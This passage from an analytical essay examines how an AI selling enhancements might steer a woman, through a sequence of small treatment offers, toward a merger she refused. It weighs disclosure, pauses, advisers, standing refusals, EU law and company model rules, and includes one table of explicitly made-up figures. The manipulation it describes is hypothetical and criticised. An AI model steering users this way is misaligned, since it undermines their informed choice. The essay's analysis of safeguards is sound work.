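Disclosure may lead her to distrust the AI, turn down the sleep treatment and go on sleeping badly. It can also add pressure. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), cited in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024), reports experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone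 else told them about the conflict, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. People may worry less about insulting a machine, but a written disclosure from a third party, which she can read at home, still seems safer than one from the AI in the middle of an offer.

### Separating what people learn from what they agreed to

The order effect is the gap in acceptance between a series of offers and a single full description. It doesn't prove manipulation, because the gap may come partly from what people learned from the treatments. To separate this learning from the effect of having said yes several times, researchers need a group that gets the same treatments without being asked to agree to each one.

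Participants could agree once, at the start, to let a lottery decide which treatments they receive. Every group would give this general consent, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. No ethics committee would let researchers hide a plan for brain surgery, so the endpoint would have to be something milder that all the participants had already refused, such as wearing a monitor all day. The results might look like this (the figures are made up):

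| Path described at the start? | Agreed to each treatment separately? | Had the treatments before deciding? | Accepted the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29% |
| Yes | No | No | 24% |

Here the order effect is 9 points. Not knowing the path accounts for 2 of them, agreeing to each treatment for another 2, and having had the treatments for 5. A company that looked only at the total might conclude that it was manipulating people, when most of the effect came from people's experience of the treatments.

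Those 5 points could still include habituation as well as learning. Researchers could ask some people about the endpoint as soon as those people know how well the treatments work, and ask others a year later. If acceptance keeps rising after people have stopped learning, habituation is the more likely reason. The treatments should also be ones that nearly everyone accepts, or the lottery will give them to people who would have turned them down. The experiment would need more than 8,000 people in each group to detect a 2-point gap reliably.

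### Pauses and reversible steps

The AI could wait longer between offers, but this may help the AI more than it helps her. In the 1999 experiment on timing, people were far more likely to agree to the same person's second request after a two-day wait. A long gap also gives her more time to get used to the last treatment.

A wait between hearing an offer and answering it protects her better, because she can talk to friends and reread her reasons for refusing the merger. The wait should come before she says yes, since the low-ball experiments suggest that people stick to a decision even after the terms get worse. To back out during a cooling-off period, she would have to overcome her own commitment. For a healthy person considering an enhancement, a few weeks' delay usually does little harm.

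Making the steps reversible limits the damage from a mistake. It would help the self-torturer, who wants to go back and can't. It would do little for a woman whose preferences change at each step, because she would no longer want to go back. Reversibility also makes it easier to persuade someone to take a step. She may accept the implant because surgeons can remove it, and then find that the merger seems a smaller step than it did before.

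Her doctors could make better use of the implant's reversibility by switching it off for a month before she decides about the merger. She would then decide while living something closer to her old life, and if she still wanted to merge, habituation to the implant would be less likely to explain her choice. She would have to put up with a worse memory for that month. She would also need to know that her doctors would switch the implant back on regardless of her decision, or she might agree to the merger just to get it back.

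### An independent adviser

US transplant hospitals must give living organ donors an independent advocate, who makes sure they understand the operation and are free to back out. An adviser could do the same for the woman. He might point out that accepting help with her sleep was little evidence of whether she wants to merge, and could pass on her refusal if she found it awkward to give.

The adviser would need to know her whole history, including why she refused the merger, since an adviser who saw only the latest offer might find nothing wrong with it. The AI shouldn't choose him, because it could learn which advisers' clients tend to say yes. Even a good adviser can't do much if her preferences have really changed, because she will tell him sincerely that she wants the merger. He may also be too cautious, since people are more likely to blame him for an operation that went badly than for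 a benefit she never had.

### Words for saying no

Schlund and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard. An experimenter asked people to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search in another room. Some people were told that they could refuse, and others were told what to say if they wanted to refuse, such as "I'd rather not". Afterwards, everyone rated how free they had felt to say no, from 1 to 7.

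| | Felt free to refuse | Handed over the phone |
|---|---|---|
| First study (174 people), told they could refuse | 4.25 | 80% |
| First study, told how to refuse | 4.71 | 70% |
| Second study (323 people), told they could refuse | 4.51 | 83% |
| Second study, told how to refuse | 4.83 | 78% |

The words made people feel freer in both studies. Across the two studies combined, an estimated 7 percentage points fewer people handed over their phones, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Compliance had fallen much further in a pilot, from 95% to 58%, but the pilot had only 38 people, and experiments that small can be misleading.

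People rated their freedom after answering, and having just refused may have made refusing seem easier. But this probably can't explain the whole difference. Even if those who refused rated their freedom two points higher than everyone else, 10 more refusals per hundred people would raise the average by only 0.2, less than half the increase in the first study.

Most people handed over their phones even when they had the words to refuse. To make refusing easier, an AI could give the woman a sentence such as "I've decided against this, please don't ask again", but it shouldn't expect the sentence to offset the effect of five years of arranged offers.

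Reminding people that they are free to refuse may make them more likely to agree. In 2013 Christopher Carpenter published a meta-analysis of experiments in which requesters added words such as "but you are free to accept or refuse". According to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, it covered 42 studies with more than 22,000 people, and the reminder doubled the chance that people would agree. Reactance could explain this, since people have less need to defend a freedom that the requester has just acknowledged.

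Later work gives good reason to doubt the size of the effect. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. If 30% of people would agree without the reminder, about 49% would agree with it. But only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, or about 34% agreeing. That estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 47%. Guéguen helped introduce the technique, so the doubts about his data matter here too. His co-author Alexandre Pascual worked on the 2023 analysis that found these weaknesses in the evidence for the technique.

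Telling people they are free to refuse is poor evidence that an AI is being fair. The reminder may raise acceptance or have no effect, and in earlier experiments with the phone request, it didn't make people feel any freer.

### A refusal that stands

A standing refusal is an instruction that bars certain offers until the person withdraws it. The simplest version would bar the AI only from proposing the merger again, so it could keep arranging smaller treatments until she asked for the merger herself.

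A broader version would bar every offer that leads toward the merger, but almost any improvement might do that. Better sleep could give her the energy to read about implants, and a successful knee operation could make her less afraid of surgeons.

Suppose the rule bars any offer that raises her chance of eventually accepting the merger. In the earlier example, help with her sleep raised that chance from 10% to 15%, so the AI would have to let her sleep badly. Allowing small increases doesn't solve the problem. A limit of 2 percentage points per offer would let ten offers raise the chance from 10% to 30%. A limit of 5 points in total would prevent that, but the sleep treatment would use it up, and the AI could never offer her memory support. Both limits would also count increases that came from her learning something relevant.

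It would be better to restrict how the AI chooses its offers. While her refusal of the merger stands, the AI would make the offers it would have made if the merger didn't exist. It would still offer help with her sleep, because she sleeps badly. It would offer the implant only if the implant was worth having for its own sake, and at a time that suited her health.

Auditors could test this by building a second version of the system with no merger to sell. The company would also have to remove indirect incentives from that version, such as a reward for selling "advanced" treatments that prepare people for the merger. The auditors would then give both versions the same simulated patients and compare the offers, their order and the time between them. If the version that sells mergers offers implants sooner than the other version does to people who have refused to merge, the merger is influencing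 its choices.

Under this rule, she might still end up merging through treatments she chose for other reasons. But the AI would not have steered her toward merging, and she would keep the benefits that a stricter rule would deny her.

A standing refusal could also keep her from hearing news that would change her mind. If she refused because the merger was permanent, she might want to know that surgeons had learned to undo it. She could say in advance what kinds of news she wants and ask somebody other than the AI to send it. She should decide whether to withdraw the refusal without being prompted. If the AI could ask every month whether she still wanted the refusal in place, it would in effect be offering her the merger every month.

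### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
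3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This can be the aim or just the effect.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Honest offers could meet the second condition, because a manipulative technique need not be deceptive. The guidelines describe such techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. They also cover systems that learn to manipulate during training, so no human has to intend the manipulation. However, the law firm Freshfields notes that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

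An order effect would help to show distortion only to the extent that it made decisions less informed. In the made-up experiment, the 2 points that came from not knowing the path would be the clearest evidence. Points that came from learning about the treatments would count in the company's favour.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the relevant factors. These are reasons to look at the series as a whole and to take a permanent merger seriously. But if the woman is healthy and glad afterwards, a regulator would have to argue that living a life she once refused is itself a harm, and it isn't clear that a court would agree. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,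 whichever is higher. Its guidelines aren't binding, so the courts may take a different view.

The Act's preamble also protects lawful medical practices such as physical rehabilitation, provided they meet medical standards. That should cover the physiotherapist who starts with easy exercises, but is less likely to cover a company that sells enhancements to healthy people.

Consumer law may cover more cases, because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from leaving out important information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. A plan to lead a customer to something she has refused could well count as such information. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, and its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the rules on misleading omissions and aggressive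 practices.

Article 10(1) of the proposal would also ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports. This might cover the order of offers within an app, but it is less clear that several conversations spread over five years count as an interface. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the law would protect the decision to keep using a service, so the rules could apply while she keeps her implant as well as when she buys it. They leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

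Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much to users. That would be a serious weakness here, since the woman can hardly complain about a connection between offers that she hasn't noticed. The proposal isn't law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

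### What AI companies ask of their own models

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to influence people by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It also suggests a check much like Breakey's sunlight test: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda and treat concealing relevant facts as one way of steering.

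An AI that hid its plan for the merger would break both sets of rules. The rules are harder to apply to an AI that only follows a pattern it learned in training, because it may have no agenda and nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing. The company would have to look for the pattern across many customers, since it wouldn't be visible in a single conversation.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, covers manipulation on a much larger scale. In September 2025 the company extended it to models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. One woman's merger would fall far below that threshold, but a system that led millions of people to accept something they had refused might reach it.
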